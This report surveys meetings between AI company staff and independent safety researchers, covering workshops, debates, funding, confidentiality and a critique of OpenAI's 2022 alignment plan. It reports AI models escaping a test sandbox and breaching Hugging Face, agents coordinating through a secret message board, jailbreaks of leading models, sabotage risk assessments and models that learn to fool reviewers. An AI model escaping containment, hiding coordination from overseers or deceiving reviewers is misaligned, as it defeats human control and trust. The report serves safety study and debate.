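# Meetings between AI company staff and independent safety researchers: purposes, participants and risks

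## What these meetings are and how they developed

Staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems regularly meet independent researchers who study the dangers of those systems. Some meetings are workshops with hundreds of guests; others are small working sessions, debates between two people, or an afternoon in a park. They usually discuss AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its developers intend, along with how to test such systems and how governments should regulate the companies. One series, the Alignment Workshops, began in San Francisco in February 2023 and had been held in eight cities on three continents by July 2026.

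In this report, an AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An independent researcher is anyone who studies AI safety and does not work for an AI lab, such as a professor or a tester at a government body like the UK's AI Security Institute. Some are less independent than others because they receive money that traces back to the labs, test models under contract or used to work at a lab. A convening is an organised meeting that brings the two groups together for a stated purpose. They often argue about an alignment proposal, which is a lab's or researcher's stated plan for making an AI system act as its developers intend. Convenings do not include talks among the labs alone, such as the 2026 discussions that The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

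The two groups have reason to meet because they know different things. Lab staff work with models before release and know what their employers plan to do with them, while outsiders mostly learn this when a company chooses to publish. In Seoul in July 2026, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI spoke about AI systems that carry out AI research, which could speed up progress beyond what safety work and policy can absorb. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he had to leave open how far the labs have already automated their research. Distance from the labs can also make outside work less useful. At the London workshop in March 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind complained that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how labs train and deploy models. He asked for theory that makes testable predictions and accounts for the cost of computing,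 as FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) records.

Outsiders bring knowledge that company staff may lack. A government tester can compare models from several companies, which a lab cannot easily do with its rivals' unreleased systems. In San Diego in December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK institute reported that attackers could still get past the safeguards of every leading model, though for some models the time they needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months (FAR.AI, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). Outsiders are also freer to raise subjects that company employees would probably avoid. In Singapore in April 2025, Mark Brakel gave a short talk on the tactics that large AI companies use to resist regulation (FAR.AI, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025).

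That freedom tends to shrink as access grows. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that runs the Alignment Workshops, also does paid consulting for companies that build AI models. It says in its policy page *We are committed to transparency* that non-disclosure agreements often stop it from commenting on this work, including its tests of unreleased models.

### The main formats

Large workshops are the most visible kind of meeting. In San Diego the programme combined expert talks with breakout discussions and time for one-to-one conversations, which may matter more than the talks. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, kyungeunlim (2026), a newcomer to the field who attended in London, described applying with a statement of background, goals and the people worth meeting. The organisers invited roughly 15% of the applicants from kyungeunlim's research fellowship. An app listed all attendees and let them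 book meetings with each other; kyungeunlim had three or four a day and met a possible collaborator during a coffee break. This is the experience of one person looking for a way into the field, so it is weak evidence of what senior lab staff get out of the event.

Working meetings are much smaller, often by invitation, and meant to produce a specific result. On 13 February 2026, FAR.AI held a meeting in San Francisco where about 25 researchers from labs, government institutes, universities and independent organisations discussed how to detect deception by AI models. Speakers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute and the research group Cadenza Labs presented their work. The participants then split into groups, one of which collected around 30 ideas for testing lie detectors and ranked them by vote.

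In the last session that day, participants tried to agree on standards for judging research on deception detection. FAR.AI had drafted 13 principles. The participants added two, then voted on whether each was a must-have, a nice-to-have or neither. FAR.AI's *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 voters thought it essential to know how easily a method would carry over to new model designs. Only two thought it essential to show what happens when developers train a model against the detector. Nine wanted to drop that principle, several of them because they saw it as a large research question in its own right. A vote among 25 people isn't binding, but it shows where specialists from rival institutions agree, which a day of lectures rarely does.

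A one-to-one debate, with or without a moderator, leaves a more detailed record of a single disagreement. In December 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of the start-up Conjecture debated how hard alignment is on Slack, and the transcript is public. However, neither man worked for one of the large labs.

Informal gatherings need no programme. In 2026 Dony Christie, a community organiser, invited people to a Sunday picnic in a San Francisco park, chosen because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He hoped that people from the labs might one day meet in such a place and work out a deal. A couple of dozen guests came. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a researcher from a productivity software company debating with a protest organiser who had spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI. It is unclear whether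 anyone from the two labs came. Informal contact probably happens more reliably around larger events. The evening party at the New Orleans workshop in 2023 drew over 500 people, more than three times as many as the workshop itself.

### The Alignment Workshops, 2023 to 2026

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University together organised the first workshop in the series, on 27 and 28 February 2023. FAR.AI's list of *Past Events* gives the attendance as 80. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened with remarks on the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Other speakers covered how a misaligned system might take over and how to interpret the inner workings of a neural network. The organisers later released recordings and transcripts, including the audience's questions and interruptions.

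FAR.AI hosted the second workshop in New Orleans on 10 and 11 December 2023, just before NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports that the 149 participants came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities, nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, and government agencies. The program included 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks. In one session, Zico Kolter got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to explain how to hotwire a car, live before an audience that included people from OpenAI. Two meetings followed in 2024, one in Vienna in July with 129 participants (FAR.AI, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024) and one in Santa Cruz in October with 160 (FAR.AI, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024).

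Over 150 people attended a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, with more than 40 presentations in one day. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI explained the company's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks from its models before they materialise.

The largest meeting so far, held in San Diego in December 2025, drew over 300 researchers. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described how the company had assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work of its users or developers. The assessment took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Bowman also said that working with a real deployment had exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI told the same audience that an AI model now reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal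 code. Outsiders have few other chances to learn such details, especially by questioning staff in person.

More than 200 people attended the London meeting in March 2026. Two officials from the EU AI Office explained how the code of practice under the EU's AI Act works and where safety researchers could strengthen it. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed that independent organisations verify whether AI systems meet safety standards.

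The Seoul workshop, on 6 July 2026, brought together nearly 200 people and had a more international programme. Jiayu Shen of the Chinese company Alibaba presented its specification for how its models should behave, which turns six principles into 43 guidelines, and admitted that nobody has solved how to check a model against the whole document. Noam Brown of OpenAI warned outside testers that common testing practice can understate a model's abilities. GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on one cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking before it answered, so the scores hid a large improvement. A test that allows little computing can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless, and Brown wanted testers to measure performance across a range of computing budgets. A panel with members from the EU, British and Korean institutes and from Harvard compared how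 their jurisdictions oversee AI.

The attendance figures are FAR.AI's own, and they depend on the occasion, because several of the workshops are held alongside big conferences whose visitors are already in town. Attendance at the workshops beside NeurIPS doubled between 2023 and 2025, and at those beside ICML, another large conference, it rose by about half between 2024 and 2026. The series is growing, though more slowly than a comparison of 80 with 300 would suggest. In January 2026 FAR.AI planned to move from two workshops a year to three, but it lists only two for 2026, in London and Seoul. The upcoming meetings on its *Events* page are policy conferences in Brussels and Washington.

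### Organisers, money and recordings

Each workshop has a programme committee, and lab employees have usually held a minority of its seats. Google DeepMind staff held one of five seats for the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* and one of five for the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop*. The Bay Area member, Anca Dragan, was also a professor at Berkeley. The five members for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* included Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse, who divides his time between Anthropic and the University of Toronto. One of the four members for the *London Alignment Workshop* came from Google DeepMind. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* was an exception, as both named members were academics, one from KAIST in South Korea and one from Fudan University in China.

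Most of the traceable money comes from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop. In April 2025 it recommended a further $6.65 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and other field-building, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025). The labs contribute to the organiser indirectly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's main backers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, supports that fund. FAR.AI limits its revenue from for-profit AI developers and charities acting on their behalf to 10% of its total.

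A cap of this kind is a response to two worries that recur throughout the debate about these meetings, conflict of interest and capture. A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money, career or friendship, that could bias a person's professional judgement. Capture happens when people meant to scrutinise an industry come to serve its interests, whether or not they intend to. Someone can have a conflict of interest for years and still judge fairly, so finding one does not prove capture.

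Everything at the London and Seoul workshops was off the record by default, including messages on the event's platforms. Journalists could report a conversation only if the participant clearly agreed, and a plenary session only if the speaker chose to go on the record. This policy is stricter than the Chatham House Rule, a common convention under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended. The nonprofit Fathom applied the Chatham House Rule at a series of AI meetings that it describes in *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), and published quotations only with the speakers' consent.

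FAR.AI posts recordings of many talks on YouTube. For San Diego it lists 32 sessions by title, each with a single speaker. The list omits the closing panel of staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a panel of the leading funders of alignment research. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the public can watch the prepared talks more easily than the panels where lab staff had to answer questions together.

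### Three views of what the meetings are for

Some people think meetings should build trust and lead to joint work, so that both sides can raise problems they would not discuss in public. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) makes a related case for meetings between countries. Others want meetings to produce public critiques of the labs' alignment proposals, so that anyone can see where the experts disagree and why. Conjecture gave its 2022 debates a similar purpose. Still others think independent researchers should keep their distance, because they expect regular contact with the labs to weaken the independence that makes outside judgement valuable.

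## The case for private meetings that build trust

Supporters of meetings that build trust argue that lab staff and their critics find it hard to speak freely in public. A researcher at an AI lab who sees a flaw in the company's safety plan can seldom say so publicly without trouble at work. An outsider who has criticised the plan for years may find it just as awkward to concede publicly that part of it works. In private, both can say what they think and find out which of their disagreements are real. If they keep meeting, they may start to work on some of the problems together.

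The fullest written version of this argument comes from diplomacy. In October 2023 Guest and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advised organisers of AI safety talks between people from American and Chinese institutions. They had in mind a track II dialogue, in which well-connected people talk without officially representing their governments. Hardly anyone had written about such talks on AI, so they drew on three earlier conferences or series, on handbooks for track II organisers, which mostly concern violent conflict, and on their own experience, which they called limited. Their advice is therefore informed judgement rather than a tested method.

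### From repeated contact to joint work

Building trust begins with people meeting more than once. Guest and colleagues recommend shared meals and excursions, and point to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain together to discuss nuclear arms control. The conferences' busy social programme gave the scientists more chances to talk informally. Inviting the same guests every time strengthens ties and saves the organisers from explaining the rules again, while inviting new guests lets more people meet. The right balance probably differs between series of meetings.

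Familiarity alone doesn't make people candid, so meetings also need a promise not to attribute remarks. Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House Rule, which protects speakers and lets participants share a proposal without naming who first made it. That could matter a good deal between rival companies, where engineers may judge an idea more fairly if they don't know that a competitor suggested it. The case for hiding the guest list is less clear, because secrecy lowers the risk of attending but denies participants credit for being there. Organisers might do best to publish only some of the names.

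How the hosts run the discussion also affects what people will admit. Guest and colleagues want participants to work on a problem together rather than defend a position. A facilitator can help by restating a view before anyone answers it, and by pointing out areas of agreement before areas of disagreement. It helps to start with technical questions because they more often have a right answer, and people who have solved one together may find a later argument about policy easier. Facilitators should be open about why they took on the job, since participants who discover an undisclosed motive will trust them less.

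When the whole group can't agree, a smaller one may make more progress. The handbook writer Peter Jones, whom Guest and colleagues cite, suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock between their delegations because they know the same work. People who run safety tests at competing labs have a similar bond.

Candid talk then lets participants learn what the others believe and what those others can do about it, neither of which is easy to learn otherwise. Beliefs matter because a lab may hold back on a burdensome precaution if it expects its rivals not to follow. Guest and colleagues make this argument about the United States and China, each of which might neglect safety because it believes the other will. When participants find that others share their concern about safety, they lose one reason for inaction, but only if those others have some say over what their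 institutions do.

Company staff at these meetings often have very little influence over what their employer does. Guest and colleagues warn that trust suffers when an employer's actions contradict what a participant said at the meeting. Suppose a safety researcher agrees over dinner that a model needs another month of testing, and the company releases it the following week. An outsider who took the agreement for a promise will feel deceived, although the researcher never controlled the date. Organisers should therefore make sure that everyone understands the limits of everyone else's influence. Jones once dealt with a similar misunderstanding between two deadlocked sides. Each believed that its own politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Outsiders who speak of what "OpenAI wants" may be making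 the same mistake about a company with thousands of employees.

The last step is for participants to use what they have learned. Guest and colleagues expect most of the effect to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards. Some meetings also produce a text. The strongest precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. But the Institutes paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to the money. Meetings between lab staff and independent researchers usually lack the backing of such a body, so whether their conclusions are adopted depends much more on the companies' goodwill.

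### What carries over from diplomacy

Guest and colleagues expected much of their advice to apply to other kinds of safety talks, and a good part of it fits meetings between labs and outsiders. Participants come from institutions that compete or distrust each other, and they speak for themselves rather than for their employers. Attending may also damage their standing with their own side. Several Pugwash figures lost influence because compatriots thought they were consorting with the enemy, and the Johnson administration kept its distance from the conferences for fear of political attacks. Lab employees and critics who are friendly with each other could face a milder version of the same suspicion.

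Guest and colleagues' advice on commercial secrets is harder to apply to meetings about alignment proposals. They worry that safety talks could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, which would make institutions reluctant to send anyone. They suggest keeping to conceptual topics and leaving out technical specifics. That would protect the companies, but it could also produce the kind of impractical theory that Rohin Shah complained about in London.

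The biggest difference is that American and Chinese developers each have systems of their own to restrain, so each can offer restraint in return for the other's. Independent researchers have no frontier model to slow down, which makes their relationship with a company lopsided. They can offer expertise and, if they are satisfied, some public credibility that the company may want. More trust is nearly always welcome in a track II dialogue, but an outsider who is supposed to check a company's claims can trust the company too much.

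### What cooperative meetings have produced

The clearest product so far is a list of research priorities. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met at a conference in Singapore to discuss a draft by eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue. The academics had based the draft on the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments backed, and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They sent it to all participants and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as points of broad agreement among researchers who otherwise differ.

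The contributors came from an unusually wide range of organisations. Four were from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Others came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long criticised building such models at all. There were also contributors from ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. All of them contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

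Some of the names on the list also appear elsewhere, as the theory of repeated contact would predict. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI spoke at FAR.AI's workshop in Singapore the same month, and Fynn Heide helped write the 2023 advice on safety dialogues.

Song and colleagues divide the research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and severe a harm is, including secure facilities where outsiders could test a model without exposing it to theft. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify that it complies. Control covers how to monitor systems already in use, how to intervene, and how to make society better able to withstand failures.

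They also identify "areas of mutual interest", where a developer gains from sharing knowledge even with competitors. They compare these to the way Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. In AI, examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, methods of risk evaluation and some verification techniques. Outsiders who want something from the labs would do well to start with these areas, because doing so doesn't require asking anyone to act against their employer's interest.

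It is unclear how much this proves about trust. The text leaves out policy, so nobody had to agree on when a company should stop. A lab loses nothing when its staff endorse a list of worthwhile research, especially one that draws on the lab's own agenda. Selecting points of broad agreement also tends to leave out disputed ones, which in this field are often important. Still, people from Google DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped shape the document, and it gives funders and governments a starting point that neither camp could easily have supplied alone.

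The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced how a small group of Chinese scientists who worried about AI in the late 2010s grew into a national network of safety institutions. It found that prominent Chinese experts helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though secondary to economic growth, by attending the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signing a global statement on extinction risk. This supports the idea that including people in international discussions changes what they can argue for at home. It is weaker evidence for confidentiality, because the summit was highly visible and the statement was public.

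In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met privately in Geneva with Chinese experts, some of them from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. DailyAI, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent. The Chinese experts could therefore explain how researchers in China saw the risks, but not to the large Chinese companies that might have had to act on them.

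A more recent visit raises the same difficulty. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on how China approaches AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the group's chief executive, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said their discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of an international effort to slow the most powerful systems. Both had contributed to the Singapore list. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

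Ng recalled that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. These are useful questions, since each side's willingness to slow down depends partly on what it believes about the other. But Maxwell relied on a Politico report that gives mainly the visitors' side, and nothing public shows what OpenAI's staff thought of the answers.

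Concordia also couldn't speak for the Chinese government. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on American labs to pace their work, and the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A visitor from a Beijing nonprofit can explain that position well, but an OpenAI employee who took the explanation as an offer from the government would be making the mistake that Guest and colleagues warned about.

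### The gatherings of 2026

Private contact became much more urgent in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of their hacking skills, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had put the models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and had reduced their usual safeguards. The models got out by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents had coordinated through a secret message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages.

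Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast. Then, on 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Over the following days, staff at several companies discussed how to raise awareness of the risks in office channels, encrypted chats and at private dinners. A New York Times report, republished in The Irish Times, is based on interviews with about a dozen employees, some of whom had begun to press senior executives for a pause.

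Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced one group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, two days after Coxon's post. It had begun as an informal side project and aimed to create stronger safeguards and help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. Mishkin asked people who were thinking of leaving to also consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

As far as the reporting shows, these meetings were almost entirely among employees. They show that trust can form quickly among people at competing companies, but not whether it would extend to an independent researcher. The coalition is a partial exception because Mishkin had already left OpenAI. The San Francisco picnic included outsiders, but may not have included anyone from either lab.

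The clearest case of insiders and outsiders working together that summer was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The two nonprofits published their own analysis in the same week as OpenAI's technical report. Both nonprofits had sent people to the Singapore conference the year before. OpenAI had an emergency and obvious reasons to want outside assessors, so this doesn't show that the conference led to their access. But a company in that position will probably turn first to people it already knows.

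Such an arrangement can be fragile. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired him, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in the handling of information, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. It gave no details that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

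In a joint letter, the three denied foul play in their dealings with METR and worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Whoever is right, the outsiders lost the person they had been working with. It therefore helps anyone building trust with a lab to have more than one contact there, and written terms of access that still apply after an employee leaves.

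The September messages also give a reason not to rely on private talk. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger report that one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had only made public "what we've all been saying", and another was glad that he "took the group chat public". People had learned from private conversations that their colleagues shared their fears, as the theory predicts, but the wider debate came only after someone broke the privacy. A defender of private meetings could answer that Coxon's post had such a strong effect because so many colleagues already agreed with him and were ready to back him up. Both could be true, and one episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right. John Schulman, a prominent AI researcher, had made a similar case for openness when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by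 lab employees, because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

Goodwill between AI companies does not always lead to an agreement. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to a deal to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks (The Straits Times, *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*). Any such talks raise fears about competition law.

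### What outsiders can check

The main objection to private meetings is that outsiders have to take the participants' word for what happened, even if everyone behaves well. A researcher who comes away reassured cannot pass on the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether that confidence is justified or comes from friendly feeling. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but added that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). A small group of companies and invited guests who keep their conversations secret would not be much better.

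The usual reply is that a private conversation can have a public result. Organisers can publish a readout, a summary that normally leaves out who said what. Guest and colleagues suggest that it could set out the participants' shared concerns, the steps they would like to see and their remaining disagreements. Joint or parallel publications allow a stricter check. Readers can compare the METR and Redwood analysis with OpenAI's own report on the same incident, or check a year or two after the Singapore list whether the labs have shared their risk thresholds. FAR.AI also published the vote counts from its deception workshop.

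This answers the objection for only some meetings. The public learned of the Geneva talks from a newspaper, months after they took place. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter carried takeaways from the forum the group held in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, but as of late November none of its headlines mentioned the visit to OpenAI. The private dinners left no record. Where a readout exists, the participants chose what went into it. An outsider can test its claims, but cannot find out whether a lab employee admitted something alarming that the group agreed to leave out.

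Asilomar's organisers dealt with this by inviting journalists. Paul Berg, who led the conference, later thought that their presence had made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss the conference as a "secretive meeting". Guest and colleagues suspect that confidentiality usually matters more, but they accept that it can reduce accountability in serious and harmful ways. They defend it for unofficial talks among technical experts and think it may do more harm than good elsewhere, such as when governments meet. By that standard, a private session where researchers compare methods for detecting deception seems easy to justify. But a company that cites a meeting as evidence that its model is safe to release should have to publish enough for people who were not there to judge.

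## The case for meetings that produce public critiques

Some researchers want more from a meeting than an anonymous readout. They think a meeting is worth holding when it produces a written criticism of an alignment proposal with names attached, so that people who weren't there can check the reasoning and remember who said what.

Conjecture organised its debates in late 2022 on this principle. It modelled them on a series from the year before, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published long written exchanges between people who disagreed about AI risk. The last, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), was between Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher.

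Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing. First, a public statement is a small commitment or prediction, whereas people who only talk privately tend to shift their positions over time, sometimes unintentionally. Second, commenters point out mistakes. Third, published arguments accumulate, so the next debate can start from better versions of them. Conjecture also thought that the people building AI could not coordinate until they knew each other's positions. Readers need to know who made a prediction to hold that person to it later, but commenters can correct errors even in an anonymous text.

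### The Conjecture discussions

Conjecture invited some independent researchers and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, MIRI and two funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, giving priority to lab staff. Each pair chose a topic, by default how hard alignment is, because Conjecture disagreed with most people about that. They then wrote to each other live for about 120 minutes in a private Slack channel. Where possible, a moderator summarised the points of contention and helped the pair find their cruxes, the beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if they proved false.

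The plan was to publish tidied transcripts on a popular blog and on two online forums where much of the field debates. Participants could clarify what they had written, remove anything that seemed dangerous to spread or likely to embarrass their employer, or veto publication altogether. Conjecture offered these rights mainly for lab employees, who expected managers and communications teams to scrutinize their words.

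Four people agreed to take part: Paul Christiano, the independent researcher John Wentworth, Shah, and an OpenAI researcher whom Conjecture did not name. After the OpenAI researcher's discussion, OpenAI strongly advised the researcher not to publish it, and it stayed private. Conjecture reported that most of the people it contacted were keen, but that many later said their organisations would not let them share their views publicly. It then paused the project, disappointed by this resistance and by how much time the discussions had taken.

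*2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023) lists two published transcripts, one of Christiano with Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour and one of Shah with Conjecture's Connor Leahy. The list does not include the Wentworth discussion, which Conjecture had said it would publish shortly. The project therefore produced one public debate with an employee of a large lab.

Comments under Conjecture's account corrected it in two places. Shah identified himself as the DeepMind participant and wrote that he did not expect heavy scrutiny from his employer. The transcript was delayed because Conjecture still had to clean it up, and he had not yet sent it to anyone at DeepMind for approval. He thought it mostly inaccurate to say that DeepMind had discouraged him from speaking about AI risk. When another reader asked which organisations had refused, Conjecture admitted that it had overgeneralised. It answered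 that people from MIRI and the two funders had not been interested at the time, while those from Anthropic had said they stayed out because their company was very strict about public communication and very wary of bad publicity.

The commenters found mistakes, as Conjecture had hoped, although the mistakes were Conjecture's own. In Conjecture's corrected account, three labs each behaved differently. Conjecture, a small start-up, blamed part of its trouble on its low standing in the field, so a better-known host might have had more success.

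The debate between Christiano and Alfour also contains the sort of predictions that Conjecture wanted. According to Conjecture's transcript, Christiano expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano also thought that concern about the risks would delay development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle. Anyone can now compare these figures with what the labs did, but the comparison is difficult, and predictions commit people much less if they haven't agreed how to measure the result. Alfour remarked that spending on alignment is hard to distinguish from spending on saving face after a small accident, and Christiano suspected that they would disagree about what counted as alignment work.

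### MIRI's challenge to labs and readers

In December 2022 MIRI tried to get public criticism without holding a meeting. Rob Bensinger, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), passed on a message from his colleagues Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed with the alignment plan that OpenAI had published that August, but praised the company for having a plan and publishing it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, leaving out sensitive details where necessary. Yudkowsky thought, from what he had seen, that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans, or pieces of plans, that their organisations had not agreed on. Bensinger said he had not checked this with the companies and hoped it was wrong.

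MIRI wanted written plans because they put a project's crucial assumptions in one place. People can then spot contradictions and notice when new evidence undermines something the rest of the plan depends on. A reader later added links to statements by DeepMind and Anthropic, though nothing suggests that the challenge prompted those statements.

The challenge also asked readers to critique OpenAI's plan. Yudkowsky and Soares were considering writing their own critique, but they wanted everyone else to write first so that MIRI's opinion would not anchor theirs. They hoped to find out whether the field would notice fatal flaws without them. If it depended on two people, nobody would catch whatever those two missed. Yudkowsky also asked readers to mark any point they had heard from a MIRI person "at a gathering, or the like". Meeting organisers should take that request seriously, because the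 same objection from ten researchers is much weaker evidence if they all heard it at the same event.

One reader spent about two hours writing a reply with 13 numbered points. The reader believed that three were original and three came almost directly from MIRI, but could not say where the other seven came from. Critiques in such a small field probably can't be completely independent, but organisers can preserve some independence by collecting them in writing before the participants talk to each other.

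### A worked example: OpenAI's 2022 plan

A useful critique first identifies whose plan it is and what the plan assumes, including assumptions the lab never stated. The critic links each objection to one assumption and gives the lab's best reply. This usually reveals the main point of disagreement, and the critic can then say what evidence would change each side's mind. OpenAI's plan is a good historical example because both sides argued in public and some of the evidence has since come in.

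OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out a three-part plan. First, the company would train models on human feedback, meaning that people judge a model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT this way, and people preferred it to an ordinary model 100 times larger. Second, OpenAI would train other models to help the judges, because people can't reliably judge work that is too hard for them, such as a long program with a hidden flaw. In one test, critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. Third, OpenAI would train models to do alignment research themselves, while humans reviewed the results.

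OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working no matter how capable AI became. Its more modest aim was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and help solve the remaining problems.

The reader who made the 13 points doubted that OpenAI's leadership had endorsed this as a company strategy and guessed that it belonged to the alignment team alone. A research team can promise to do research, but it usually can't commit the company to waiting for the results.

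OpenAI openly assumed that checking research is easier than doing it. Wentworth had already disputed that assumption that spring, in the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that a system trained to produce research that reviewers like will also learn to produce research that fools them. Christiano replied that whether checking is easier depends on the field. In mathematics and physics it is far easier to recognise a good answer than to find one, and alignment seemed to him to lie somewhere in the middle. Wentworth countered that those fields have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment lacks.

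Wentworth then made a counting argument that only a small fraction of the proposals that look good are good. Another commenter illustrated this with numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones will be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Picking the most impressive ones doesn't help, because that again selects for appearance.

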